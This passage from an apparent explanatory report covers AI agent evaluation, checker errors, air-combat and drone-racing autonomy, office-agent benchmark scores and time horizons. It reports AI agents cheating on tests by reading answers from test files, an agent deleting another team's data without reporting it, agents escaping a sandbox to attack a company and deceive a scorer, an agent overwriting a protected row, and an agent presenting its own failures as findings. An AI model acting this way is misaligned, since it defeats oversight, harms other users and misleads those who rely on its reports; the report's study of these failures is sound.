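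The effect of such errors depends on how often the agent succeeds. Suppose it truly completes 200 of 1,000 tasks, the checker never passes bad work, and 10.7% of the recorded failures are really successes, as in the 16 cases above. The checker then records about 896 failures, of which about 96 are really successes. It has rejected nearly half of the agent's good work, and training on those verdicts would discourage such work. If the agent truly completes 500 tasks, the same error rate means the checker rejects only about 60 of its 500 successes.

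Dong and colleagues sampled only failures, so their audit can't show how often bad work passes. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) suggests that bad work can pass often. Kouremetis gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks and audited each attempt. With no instruction against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but honestly solved only 26.1%. The other passes came from methods such as finding published solutions online or reading the answer from the test's own files.

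The UK government's AI Security Institute defines cheating as reaching a goal through a shortcut that the task forbids or was never meant to allow, whether or not the model intends to deceive anyone. Cheating needn't involve breaking into anything. *OSWORLD 2.0* gives the example of a task that asks for the shortest walking route. If the checker looks only at the places along the way, an agent can pass with a driving route. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever the checker accepts, so a model can learn to take such shortcuts habitually.

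The AI security firm Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives more of the ranking, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both at 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 at 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8%. One agent, asked to free space in a shared file store, deleted 9,100 MB that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

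The uncertainty ranges are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5), so the order of neighbouring models means little. But the gap between rates under 1% and over 60% is far too large to be chance, which suggests that training on imperfect verdicts doesn't inevitably lead to frequent cheating. Gray Swan also sells private tests to AI developers, though Faisal reports that it pays for the public ones itself.

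A faulty altimeter will mislead an autopilot, but the autopilot won't try to alter the altimeter. AI agents sometimes do try to manipulate the systems that measure their performance. In July 2026, according to Faisal, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer.

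### Checkpoints along the way

One remedy is to score the work at more than one point. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test built at the chipmaker Nvidia, divides 305 computer tasks into 2,814 subgoals, about nine per task, and the agent has to finish each before starting the next. If agents were scored only at the end, one that failed at the first subgoal and one that failed at the ninth would both get zero, but counting completed subgoals gives the second agent a higher score.

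Checking nine subgoals gives at most 3.3 bits of information per attempt (log₂ 10), fewer than the nine bits that nine independent verdicts could give. This is because the subgoals come in a fixed order, so an attempt has only ten possible results, from none completed to all nine. The subgoals help more with credit assignment. If a 300-step attempt stalls at the sixth subgoal, the fault probably lies in the 30 or so steps spent there, although an undetected earlier mistake can still be the cause.

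A detailed list of checkpoints can penalise an agent for reaching the goal by another valid route. *OSWORLD 2.0* uses an average of about 27 checkpoints per task but applies them all to the final state, which accepts any valid route but leaves all the feedback until the end. In *WindowsWorld* (2026), people review the intermediate checkpoints and keep only those that every valid route must pass through. The extra detail seems to make scoring more accurate. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (2026) cites a test of long web tasks, Odysseys, in which checkpoint scores agreed with people's judgements more closely than a single judgement of the whole attempt did.

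A person or a model also has to decide whether the agent has reached each checkpoint. People spent 5 to 20 hours labelling each task in *OSWorld-Pro*, more than 5,000 hours in all. Wang and colleagues then tested language models as judges. The best one, at its highest setting, cost about $250 for the whole set. In judging whether a step completed a subgoal, it scored 94.3 on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the human labels, close to a second person's 97.6.

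The model did much worse at judging whether a step had made progress, where it scored 74.7 and people scored 94.1, and whether a subgoal was possible, where it scored 61.9 and people scored 91.6. People marked 15.3% of the cases as impossible and the model only 5.1%, so training on its judgements would sometimes penalize an agent for failing at an impossible subgoal. Progress is partly a matter of opinion. Wang and colleagues give the example of a step that adds a function to a program but also introduces a bug, which a reasonable judge could count as progress or not.

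## Air combat and drone racing

A gust doesn't react to what an autopilot does, but an opposing pilot does. In the notation introduced with Sperry's stabiliser, the next state was s′ = f(s, a, w), where w was an outside disturbance. In a dogfight, a close-range fight between aircraft, the other pilot's manoeuvre b takes the place of w, and the other pilot picks it to do the most harm. If V(s) measures how good a situation is for the machine, and the opponent always finds the most damaging reply, then

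V(s) = max<sub>a</sub> min<sub>b</sub> V(f(s, a, b))

The machine should choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad. The computation needed to look ahead this way grows quickly. If each side chooses among five manoeuvres every second, there are 25 combinations after one second and nearly ten million after five. Air-combat programs have differed mainly in how they avoid this search.

### Programs that fought in simulators

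In the 1970s NASA paid for a program called Adaptive Maneuvering Logic, which Burgin and Fogel (1975) described in *An Adaptive Maneuvering Logic Computer Program*. It avoided the search by extending the opponent's recent path a short way into the future to predict where the opponent would go. It then calculated where its own aircraft would end up after each of a handful of trial manoeuvres. It scored each result with a list of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the opponent would be in front of it, and flew the manoeuvre with the highest score. The prediction was often wrong, but the program soon repeated the process with a new one, much as an autopilot's next correction deals with the errors of its last.

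*Computer-automated opponent for manned air-to-air combat simulations* evaluated two versions of a program that replaced one of the two pilots in a simulator at NASA's Langley Research Center. Both versions used the same logic to choose manoeuvres, but one had a very complete model of the aircraft's aerodynamics and the other modelled little more than lift, drag and thrust. Both "competed extremely well" against highly trained pilots, about 45 years before the contest that made automated dogfighting famous. Work under a later NASA contract to improve Adaptive Maneuvering Logic assumed that the program had complete and accurate information about its opponent's present and past states, an advantage no real pilot has.

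TacAir-Soar, a 1990s program, took on more of the pilot's job. Its developers interviewed pilots and wrote thousands of rules from what they learned, each of the form "if this is the situation, do that". The rules covered carrying out a mission, talking to people and to other simulated aircraft, and accepting new orders in flight. *Automated Intelligent Pilots for Combat Flight Simulation* (Jones, Laird and colleagues, 1999) reports that the program flew every US fixed-wing aircraft in a 48-hour military exercise in 1997. The aircraft and everything they met were simulated. As with gain scheduling, someone had to foresee each situation and write down what to do in it.

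McGrew, Roy and How (2010) had a program work out its own tactics in *Air-Combat Strategy Using Approximate Dynamic Programming*. Dynamic programming calculates the value of a situation from the values of the situations that can follow it:

V(s) = max<sub>a</sub> [r(s) + γV(s′)]

Here r is the reward for being in the situation, and γ, a number slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The exact method needs a value for every situation. In level flight at constant speed, eight numbers describe two aircraft (two position coordinates, a heading and a bank angle for each), so dividing each number's range into ten steps gives 100 million situations. With twelve numbers per aircraft, there would be 10²⁴. McGrew and colleagues therefore kept to level flight and solved the problem approximately, estimating values for a sample of situations and fitting a formula to those estimates to cover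 the rest.

The program flew a small model aircraft against an opponent's in a hall at MIT and, according to McGrew's thesis, learned to exploit the opponent's way of manoeuvring. It was helped by an aircraft that performed slightly better than the opponent's and by cameras around the hall that measured where both aircraft were.

### The AlphaDogfight Trials

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran an eight-team competition in 2019 and 2020 to test whether machine learning could master dogfighting. Heron Systems, a small company, beat Lockheed Martin in the final by 16 kills to 4 (DeMay, White and colleagues, *AlphaDogfight Trials*, 2022). On 20 August 2020, Heron's program fought an F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger, who had more than 2,000 hours in the aircraft (*Artificial intelligence easily beats human fighter pilot in DARPA trial*, Air & Space Forces Magazine). The program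 won all five fights, mostly with accurate gun attacks as the aircraft first met. Banger survived those early passes only in the fifth fight, by manoeuvring hard in three dimensions, before losing.

The rules made the contest unusually tidy. Both aircraft existed only in a simulator, and each had only a gun. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), who built Lockheed Martin's program, explain that it received the position, speed, attitude and remaining health of its opponent without any sensor noise. It acted 50 times per simulated second. The simulator did not model bullets. An aircraft damaged its opponent whenever the opponent was between 500 and 3,000 feet away and within one degree of the direction its nose was pointing. At 1,000 feet that leaves a margin of about 17 feet on either side. The damage per second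 was

(3,000 − distance in feet) ÷ 2,500

which falls from 1 at 500 feet to zero at 3,000. A fight ended when one aircraft had no health left or sank below 1,000 feet, or after 300 seconds, which counted as a draw.

These conditions supply most of what office work lacks. The program could observe the full state of the fight, a formula measured success, and the simulator ran faster than real time. The one remaining difficulty was that an untrained program almost never points its aircraft's nose within a degree of a moving opponent, so at first it receives no reward to learn from. Lockheed Martin's team added intermediate rewards based on fighter pilots' advice. The program gained points for getting behind the opponent with its nose on target, and lost them for letting the opponent do the same or for flying too low.

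The team trained one controller to manoeuvre for a safe position behind the opponent, another to take aggressive shots and a third to take cautious shots. A fourth network chose among them ten times a second. Each controller took up to a month to train on a computer with 64 processors and eight graphics chips, and the fourth network took up to a week.

Training also had to allow for an opponent who reacts. A program that practises against one opponent may learn only how to beat that one. Lockheed Martin's program began with easy scripted opponents, and once it was winning more than half its fights, it faced harder opponents, including earlier versions of itself. It trained against thirty opponents in all, most often those it found difficult. The organisers at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory trained their own programs in a similar way, using a chess rating system to estimate which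 past versions were best. All these programs relied on practice against varied opponents to prepare them for new ones, and none searched through every possible reply.

Small errors can matter more in a dogfight than in holding altitude. Pope and colleagues found that identical networks given identical inputs produced slightly different outputs on different graphics chips, by about one part in a million. Over many steps, those differences were sometimes enough to turn a win into a loss. An altitude loop would have corrected such an error, but in a dogfight a slightly different turn can change the opponent's response and then the rest of the fight. The team fixed the problem by cutting the numbers off after a few decimal places so that every chip produced the same result.

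The organisers acknowledged the contest's limits. DeMay and colleagues list "perfect state information" among its unrealistic features. According to Fortune (2020), DARPA's programme manager, Daniel Javorsek, said the result came with "plenty of caveats and disclaimers" and that pilots never trust simulation alone. Breaking Defense (2020) reported that officials thought the programs could handle a simple one-on-one fight but were far from ready for combat. US Air Force training rules forbid the kind of head-on gun attack that won most of the fights, because it risks a collision. Lockheed Martin's second-placed program also beat a graduate of the Air Force's weapons instructor course 5 to 0, so Heron's margin probably had more to do with the contest's conditions than with its particular method.

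### Flights in real aircraft

DARPA next moved to the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 whose computers can imitate other aircraft and hand control to outside software. In December 2022, several teams' programs flew it against simulated opponents over Edwards Air Force Base in California. The test team reported no major problems but found differences from the simulator. Over 21 flights up to September 2023, the teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software.

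In September 2023 the X-62A flew practice dogfights against a real F-16 with a pilot aboard. The fights began with defensive manoeuvres and progressed to nose-to-nose passes, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. DARPA announced in April 2024 that the programs had followed the safety rules human pilots use in training, and that the safety pilots never had to take over during the dogfights. It didn't say who had won. The tests showed that a learned controller could fly a full-sized fighter close to another aircraft within set rules, but not that it could beat a person outside the simulator.

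Long-range combat is less like the 2020 contest. The opponents may be tens of kilometres apart, their radars give an incomplete picture, and success depends on choosing when to turn, fire a missile or retreat. Between 28 May and 3 June 2025, the Swedish aircraft maker Saab and the German company Helsing flew a program called Centaur on a Gripen E fighter three times. On the third flight the opponent was a real Gripen D. Saab varied the starting distance, speed and angle, and at times withheld the data that command centres normally supply.

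The US Air Force's collaborative combat aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to accompany crewed fighters, also began flying in 2025, with General Atomics' YFQ-42A in August and Anduril's YFQ-44A in October. In December an uncrewed Boeing MQ-28 shot down a target drone in Australia with an air-to-air missile. Machines and people divided the decisions in these flights.

| Flight | What the machine decided | What people decided |
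|---|---|---|
| X-62A, 2022–2023 | How to manoeuvre in a dogfight | The starting positions and rules, and whether to take over |
| Gripen E with Centaur, 2025 | How to manoeuvre at long range, and when to suggest firing | Whether to fire |
| YFQ-44A, first flight, 2025 | Control and throttle settings to follow a planned route | The route, and when to return |
| MQ-28 missile test, 2025 | How to move into position | Whether to engage, from a separate crewed aircraft |

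Only the first two rows involve the kind of tactical choice that the AlphaDogfight programs made. The YFQ-44A's first flight was much more like the C-54's Atlantic crossing in 1947, because in both cases people chose the route and a machine flew it.

The Air Force gave Anduril and General Atomics contracts to build the first of these aircraft in June 2026. Six other companies will compete to develop the autonomy software (Novelly, 2026, *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen*). By late July, Anduril had production under way in Ohio (Donaldson, 2026, *Anduril Industries shows off first Ohio-built autonomous drone*). The airframes were so ready for manufacture while companies were still competing to develop the software that would make the decisions.

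### Racing drones

Drone racing is a cleaner test of whether skills learned in a simulator transfer to the real world, because crashes cost little and the results are public. Pilots steer small four-propeller aircraft through gates while watching video from an onboard camera. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, an autonomous drone that raced three human champions over three laps of a 75-metre track with seven gates.

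Swift worked out its position during a race without outside help. One program estimated it by tracking how features in the camera image moved and combining this with measurements of acceleration and rotation. The errors in this estimate built up over time, so a neural network also detected the corners of the gates, which Swift used with a map of the track to make a second estimate. A Kalman filter combined the two.

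A small neural network then turned the estimated state into a thrust and a set of rotation rates, the same commands that human pilots give. It learned entirely by reinforcement learning in a simulator. The reward measured progress towards the next gate, so the network received feedback at every step rather than only at the finish. A second term rewarded keeping the next gate in the camera's view. Like listening at the doors in the tiger example, keeping the gate in view helps only by improving the drone's estimate of the state.

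A network trained only in the simulator flew badly on the real track. Kaufmann and colleagues therefore flew an early version there while cameras around the hall recorded the drone's true position. They compared this record with the simulator's predictions and the drone's onboard estimates to measure the errors in motion and perception. The motion errors were largely repeatable, while the perception errors were partly random, so they modelled the two differently. They added both models to the simulator and continued training the network in it.

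Swift won five of nine races against Alex Vanover, four of seven against Thomas Bitmatta and six of nine against Marvin Schaepper, or 15 of 25 in total. If it were only as good as the pilots, it would still win at least 15 about one time in five, so the win count alone doesn't prove that Swift was better. Its fastest race time, half a second ahead of the best human time, is stronger evidence. Swift also reacted in 40 milliseconds, against an average of 220 for expert pilots. At the track's top speed of about 22 m/s, a drone covers 4 metres in those 180 milliseconds. The pilots had the advantage of cameras that sent four times as many images a second.

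Swift did not take its opponent into account when racing. A human pilot with a clear lead can slow down to avoid a crash, but Swift always flew for the fastest expected time. Four of its ten losses came from collisions with the other drone, four from hitting a gate and two from being slower. Kaufmann and colleagues add that people can often keep flying after a crash, which Swift was not trained to do, and that a change in lighting could make its perception fail.

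### Racing without a prepared hall

Swift's developers could install measuring equipment throughout their practice hall, but a competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025 banned external tracking and precise measurement of the track. The organisers supplied the drones, each with a single camera. A team from Delft University of Technology won with a system called MonoRace, described in a paper of the same name (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026).

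The team could not measure the real drone's errors against a true position, so during training it randomly varied the simulated drone's properties, such as drag, motor response and propeller thrust, mostly by up to 40% or 50%. The network learned to fly many different drones, and the real one only had to resemble one of them. After a repair, the team flew a cautious lap, then adjusted the assumed camera angle until the gates' predicted outlines matched those in the recorded images.

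The network has only three layers of 64 artificial neurons. It sends commands straight to the motors 500 times a second, so it replaces even the innermost control loops, which Swift had kept. At the drone's top speed of 28 m/s, it sends a new command about every 6 centimetres.

MonoRace beat three former world champions in a knockout tournament. In the organisers' results, it finished its first two races in 17.18 and 16.59 seconds, while the best human time in the tournament was 19.14. None of its three opponents recorded a finishing time against it, and the drone didn't record one in the final either. The most reliable of the team's networks succeeded on 88.4% of 43 flights but took about 23 seconds. That success rate is impressive for a drone racing at its physical limits, but far below what a passenger aircraft would need.

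The simulator predicted lap times well but crashes poorly, because it did not accurately model the camera system's position errors. In one kind of failure, hard turns exceeded the accelerometer's range, the position estimate went wrong within moments and the drone crashed. The team fixed this by making the software switch to calculated accelerations when the readings looked implausible. Learned control therefore carried over from the simulator more easily than position estimation did.

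MonoRace could not detect other drones. In a separate race with four autonomous drones on the track at once, it was fast enough to lap the others but flew into another team's drone and came third. Its vision system also depends on rectangular gates, whereas human pilots adapt to other shapes without training.

The South Korean pilot Minchan Kim later beat an autonomous drone from the Abu Dhabi team TII Racing in a best-of-nine final in January 2026, according to Dajani (2026) in *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*. Bernama, the Malaysian news agency, reports that the drone lost the last race because it failed to recover after hitting a gate. Kaufmann and colleagues had identified the same weakness in Swift.

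Other teams are reducing the equipment and engineering that racing requires. *On Your Own* (2025) presents a system that beat professional pilots in a hall with measuring equipment and was competitive with a champion in a hall without it. *SkyDreamer* (2025) drops the separate position estimate and trains one system to go from images to actions. In *Z tisíců týmů až mezi deset nejlepších* (November 2026), Brejlová described an American competition that gave every team the same drone, with a single camera and no satellite positioning.

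### Outside the contest

In a race or a simulated dogfight, what counts as a gate or an enemy is set in advance. A fighter pilot often has to work out who the enemy is, and a mistake can be deadly. On 14 April 1994, two American F-15 pilots intercepted two helicopters over northern Iraq. Electronic checks did not identify the helicopters as friendly, and the pilots flew past for a closer look and mistook them for Iraqi aircraft. The F-15s shot down both helicopters, which were US Army Black Hawks, killing all 26 people aboard. The F-15s' flight controls and missiles worked, and a faster or more accurate controller would not have corrected the misidentification.

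Some rules of engagement, which govern when forces may shoot, are easy to express in numbers, such as a boundary that aircraft must not cross or a minimum height. The X-62A's training rules were largely of this kind, which is one reason a program could follow them. Others require judgement. US forces may defend themselves against "hostile intent", but whether an aircraft flying towards a ship has hostile intent depends on its earlier behaviour, its answers to radio calls and what else is happening that day. Nobody has a formula for that, and a simulator can train a program on it only if the simulator's builders have already decided which cases count as hostile intent. Pentagon policy requires autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force, but it does not ban such weapons outright.

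A pilot may also do best by not fighting, because fuel is low, the aircraft they are escorting needs to get away, or shooting would widen a conflict. The AlphaDogfight scoring could not reward this choice, since a program that flew away for 300 seconds earned at best a draw. TacAir-Soar could change its plans when new orders arrived, but only in situations its rules covered. Training a program to make such decisions would require a score for the whole mission, and commanders may still disagree afterwards about whether the mission was worth flying.

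## How well computer-use agents do office work, and how errors build up

People can usually agree on whether an expense claim is right, so researchers can grade an office agent on its finished work. They use two measures, which give very different numbers. *Binary completion* is the share of tasks the agent finishes entirely, and a *partial score* is the average share of checkpoints it meets.

Suppose each task has 27 checkpoints and an agent has a 95% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. Its average partial score is 95%, but it meets all 27 checkpoints on only 25% of tasks, because 0.95²⁷ is about 0.25. The partial score may matter more to an employer who can easily add a missing attachment, but one who needs the right sum to reach the right supplier needs to know how often the agent gets everything right.

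### Scores from 2024 to 2026

OSWorld tests agents by giving them a working desktop computer and a short job, such as changing a setting or editing a spreadsheet. People typically take about two minutes per task. In the original trials, published in April 2024, the best agent finished about 12% of the tasks. By late 2025 the best score was 72.6%, roughly the 72% that people scored. In mid-2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 reached 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version. Some of that later gain may come from the corrections, since no agent can finish a broken task. All these figures count only fully completed tasks.

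Scores that high made it hard to tell good agents apart, so the same research group built *OSWORLD 2.0*, the test that includes the expense claim. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, 48 times as long as those in the first version. Companies rarely publish their workflows, which often contain private data, so a small team of trained annotators wrote about 90% of the tasks. They learned each field from tutorials, manuals and the software itself, and took scenarios from online discussions and their own jobs. Two people then did every task from start to finish to check that it was possible. The tasks imitate office work carefully, but many come from people who had only recently learned the job.

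In June 2026 the best agent, again Claude Opus 4.8, finished 20.6% of the tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%. The finished tasks contribute 20.6 points to the partial score, so the agent earned about 43% of the credit on average on the tasks it failed, often leaving them half done. It cost about $72 per task, or $350 for each task it finished. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished only 13.0% but cost about $25 per task, or just under $200 for each task it finished. These costs don't include paying a person to check which tasks the agents had finished.

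In September, OpenAI announced a stronger model, Astra. *GPT-6 Astra* reports that it earned a partial score of 72.6% on the part of *OSWORLD 2.0* that works without internet access, compared with 65.7% for the company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and 70.2% for Claude Opus 5. The partial score is not the share of tasks finished, which OpenAI did not report. Part of the rise from June's 54.8% may come from changes to the test, because the subset leaves out some tasks and uses a later release. The match with OSWorld's 72.6% from late 2025 is a coincidence. OpenAI also estimated that Astra needed about 40 minutes per task and Sol about 75.

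The highest scores are in Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (December 2026). The firm, which tests AI models, gave agents 52 jobs in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. The agents saw only screenshots and could act only through clicks and keystrokes. A program then checked the saved files item by item and gave partial credit. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 all scored 98%.

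Agents score much lower when an organisation judges their work by the standards it sets for its own staff. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its work, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model received a workspace, a Google account and roughly the background information a new employee would get, and had one attempt without help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the standards on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye would have rejected or sent back every piece of work if a person had submitted it. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was studying.

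*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports tests of those two newer models and four others on Epoch's work. None met the standard for employees. These results slightly understate progress, because Epoch removes tasks that AI can already do. It dropped a chart-making task after Fable 5.1 could produce an acceptable chart on most first attempts, and Epoch now partly automates that work.

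The Remote Labor Index applies a similar standard to freelance projects, including architecture, video, data analysis and graphic design. People compare each agent's work with a paid professional's. When the index appeared, the best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects, but the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Much of the work is design, so the index is only a rough guide to office work.

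| Test | Date of result | Measure | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | April 2024 | Tasks finished entirely | about 12% |
| OSWorld | Late 2025 | Tasks finished entirely | 72.6% |
| OSWorld-Verified | Mid-2026 | Tasks finished entirely | 83.5% |
| *OSWORLD 2.0*, all tasks | June 2026 | Tasks finished entirely | 20.6% |
| Remote Labor Index | 2026 | Projects at least as good as a professional's | 15.8% |
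| *OSWORLD 2.0*, all tasks | June 2026 | Partial score | 54.8% |
| *OSWORLD 2.0*, offline tasks | September 2026 | Partial score | 72.6% |
| Epoch AI's own work | October 2026 | Staff standards met | 65% |
| Artificial Analysis, 52 tasks | December 2026 | Partial score | 98% |

### Where the long tasks go wrong

Operating the software is no longer the main difficulty. In the test by Artificial Analysis, five models, including Claude Opus 5.5, lost no points to errors in clicking, typing or saving. Most of the points the top models lost were on two tasks that required following a drawn line, and Opus scored 100% on the other 50 tasks. The firm tried several ways to make the tasks harder, but none produced fair tasks that separated the top models on browser use.

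Those tasks came with a short brief and the files the agent needed. In *OSWORLD 2.0*, agents have to find much of the information themselves, and it can change while they work. In one task, an agent prepares purchase orders while messages arrive in the team chat. One message overrides an earlier rule, and a later one changes the budget and the choice of supplier. Agents tended to keep following the old instructions. GPT-5.5 edited the workbook's underlying code directly and overwrote a protected row. Claude Opus 4.7 kept the workbook intact but missed a colleague's approval.

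Agents also lose information they have already found. A long task produces more text than a model can process at once, so the model has to work from summaries of its earlier steps, and these may leave out an exact date or amount. OpenAI has tried to fix this by letting GPT-6 Astra keep notes and search its earlier work, an option that was still experimental at launch.

On a travel site in the test, an advertisement drifts across the screen and covers the page. The agent takes a screenshot and finds the close button, but the button has moved by the time the agent clicks. A control engineer would recognize this failure, because the agent is acting on an old measurement, like the autopilot that updated every 25 seconds. People close such windows without thinking, which partly explains why tasks that are easy for people can be hard for agents. Of the tasks that take a person under half an hour,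 only 11% were easy for the agents and 44% were hard.

Agents still do much worse on longer tasks. In the June results, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 finished 20% to 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model in the comparison finished more than 10% of the tasks that take 137 to 163 minutes, and none finished any task longer than that.

### The price of working through a screen

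An agent can also do office work by writing code that edits the files directly. When Artificial Analysis replaced the browser with code tools, the top models scored 2 to 3 points higher and cost much less. An attempt cost $0.087 with code and $0.17 in the browser for GPT-6.1 Terra, and $0.94 and $2.90 for Claude Opus 5.5. On longer banking tasks, code cut the cost by about 80% for Terra and 90% for a smaller model, GPT-6 Luna.

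The saving resembles that of a prepared environment, because code can change a thousand cells in one action without looking at any of them. But code can also bypass rules in the workbook that people see and use, as GPT-5.5 did when it overwrote the protected row. Code is a good choice when the file contains everything that matters, but not when the program enforces rules on screen that the file does not.

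### How errors accumulate

If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and any wrong step spoils the result, its chance of completing a 30-step task is 0.99³⁰, or 74%. Thirty steps is about the average for the original OSWorld. Over 318 steps, the average for Claude Opus 4.7 in *OSWORLD 2.0*, the chance falls to 4%.

| Chance that each step ends up right | 30 steps | 318 steps |
|---|---|---|
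| 99% | 74% | 4% |
| 99.9% | 97% | 73% |
| 99.99% | 99.7% | 97% |

An agent can move from the top row to the middle one by repairing its mistakes, even if it makes just as many. If it errs on one step in 100 but repairs nine errors in ten, only one step in 1,000 ends up wrong, and it finishes 73% of the 318-step tasks. Learning to find and fix mistakes can therefore help as much as making a tenth as many. The agents tested in June put very little effort into this.

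The published scores give a rough estimate of the real error rate. The leading agents, including Claude Opus 4.7, finished 79% to 83% of the short OSWorld tasks, which implies that they got each step right 99.2% to 99.4% of the time over 30 steps. Opus 4.7, acting one step at a time, finished 13.9% of the long tasks in an average of 318 steps, which also implies 99.4%. A constant error rate per step would explain both results.

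Claude Opus 4.8's results don't fit this pattern. Acting one step at a time, it used about 190 tool calls per task and finished 18.5% of tasks. When it could send several actions together, it used about 482 calls and finished 20.6%. The same arithmetic gives an error on 0.9% of calls in the first setting and 0.3% in the second. The rate probably fell because the agent added many actions that carried almost no risk, not because it became almost three times as careful. Most of the risk probably lay in a few decisions, such as which of two conflicting messages to follow.

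An autopilot's errors don't accumulate because it keeps correcting them. Suppose random gusts push an aircraft up or down by about 1 m each second. Without correction, the typical error grows to 18 m after 318 seconds and 60 m after an hour. If the autopilot removes a tenth of the error each second, the typical error settles at 2.3 m and stays there for the rest of the flight. In office work, a wrong cost centre on an expense claim stays wrong until the agent checks and corrects it, and by then some actions, such as a payment, may be impossible to undo.

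Training by imitation can make errors build up faster still. A model trained only on recordings of competent people has seen only the situations that competent people get into. In 2010 the robot-learning researchers Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved that if such a model departs from the expert's choice with probability ε at each step, measured in situations the expert would reach, its extra penalty over T steps is at most T²ε, where the penalty for each wrong step is at most 1. The bound grows with the square of T because the model can make its first mistake at any of the T steps, and may then get every later step wrong if it reaches a situation that no recording covers.

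With ε at one in 10,000, the limit is 0.09 extra wrong steps for a 30-step task and about 10 for a 318-step task. A model that recovered at once from each mistake would average 0.03 wrong steps over the longer task. The quadratic growth is a worst case. A year later, Ross, Bagnell and a colleague showed how to bring it close to linear by asking the expert what to do in the situations that the learner's own mistakes lead to. Reinforcement learning offers a similar benefit, because the agent practises from wherever its own actions take it. Abhishek Das's report that web agents trained mainly by imitation could manage only five to ten steps reliably fits this account of how errors build up.

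### The time horizon

Step counts are hard to compare because different agents divide the same job differently. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses human time instead. It collects software tasks and records how long people took to do them. An agent's *time horizon* is the length of task, in human time, at which it succeeds half the time. An agent with a five-hour horizon has about an even chance of completing a task like those in METR's collection that takes a person five hours. The agent doesn't necessarily work for five hours itself, and it can't do everything a person does in that time.

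At the start of 2026, the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, reached about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The interval was wide because the collection of tasks included few very long ones, and the best models could already do most of the collection. METR extended the collection, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published new results in November (2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, puts GPT-6 Astra's horizon at about a working week and says that horizons now double every 3.6 months. From 2019 to 2025, they doubled a little less than twice a year.

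Estimates of how fast time horizons grow are more reliable than estimates of the horizons. A reanalysis by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. Doubling times changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the task times as large as the differences between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

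In 2025 Toby Ord proposed a simple model of what happens at other task lengths, and found that it fitted METR's early data reasonably well. In this model an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying. If h is the horizon, the chance of finishing a task of length t is

success = 2<sup>−t/h</sup>

The formula can be turned round to find the length at which an agent reaches any given success rate.

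| Success rate | Task length as a share of the horizon | Length if the horizon is 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 40 hours |
| 80% | 0.32 | 13 hours |
| 90% | 0.15 | 6 hours |
| 99% | 0.0145 | 35 minutes |

If Ord's model is right, an agent that can do a week's work half the time is dependable only for jobs of about half an hour. Later evidence suggests that agents do worse than the model predicts on short tasks and better on long ones. METR originally estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% success rate on tasks of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% success rate on tasks of only 27 minutes. Given the 50% figure, Ord's formula predicts 93 minutes at 80%.

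Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Among tasks 2 to 30 minutes long, longer ones were barely harder for AI, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily with length. Extending a system's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If the failure rate per minute were constant, both would require the same tenfold improvement.

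The two versions of OSWorld also test whether the failure rate per minute is constant. Claude Opus 4.8 finished 83.5% of tasks in the original, where the median length was two minutes. At a constant failure rate, it would finish a typical *OSWorld 2.0* task, which is 48 times as long, with probability 0.835⁴⁸, or about 0.02%. It finished 20.6% of the tasks in *OSWorld 2.0*. Variation in task length doesn't explain the gap. Even if every *OSWorld 2.0* task that takes a person less than an hour took only 20 minutes, a constant failure rate would predict only about 5% overall.

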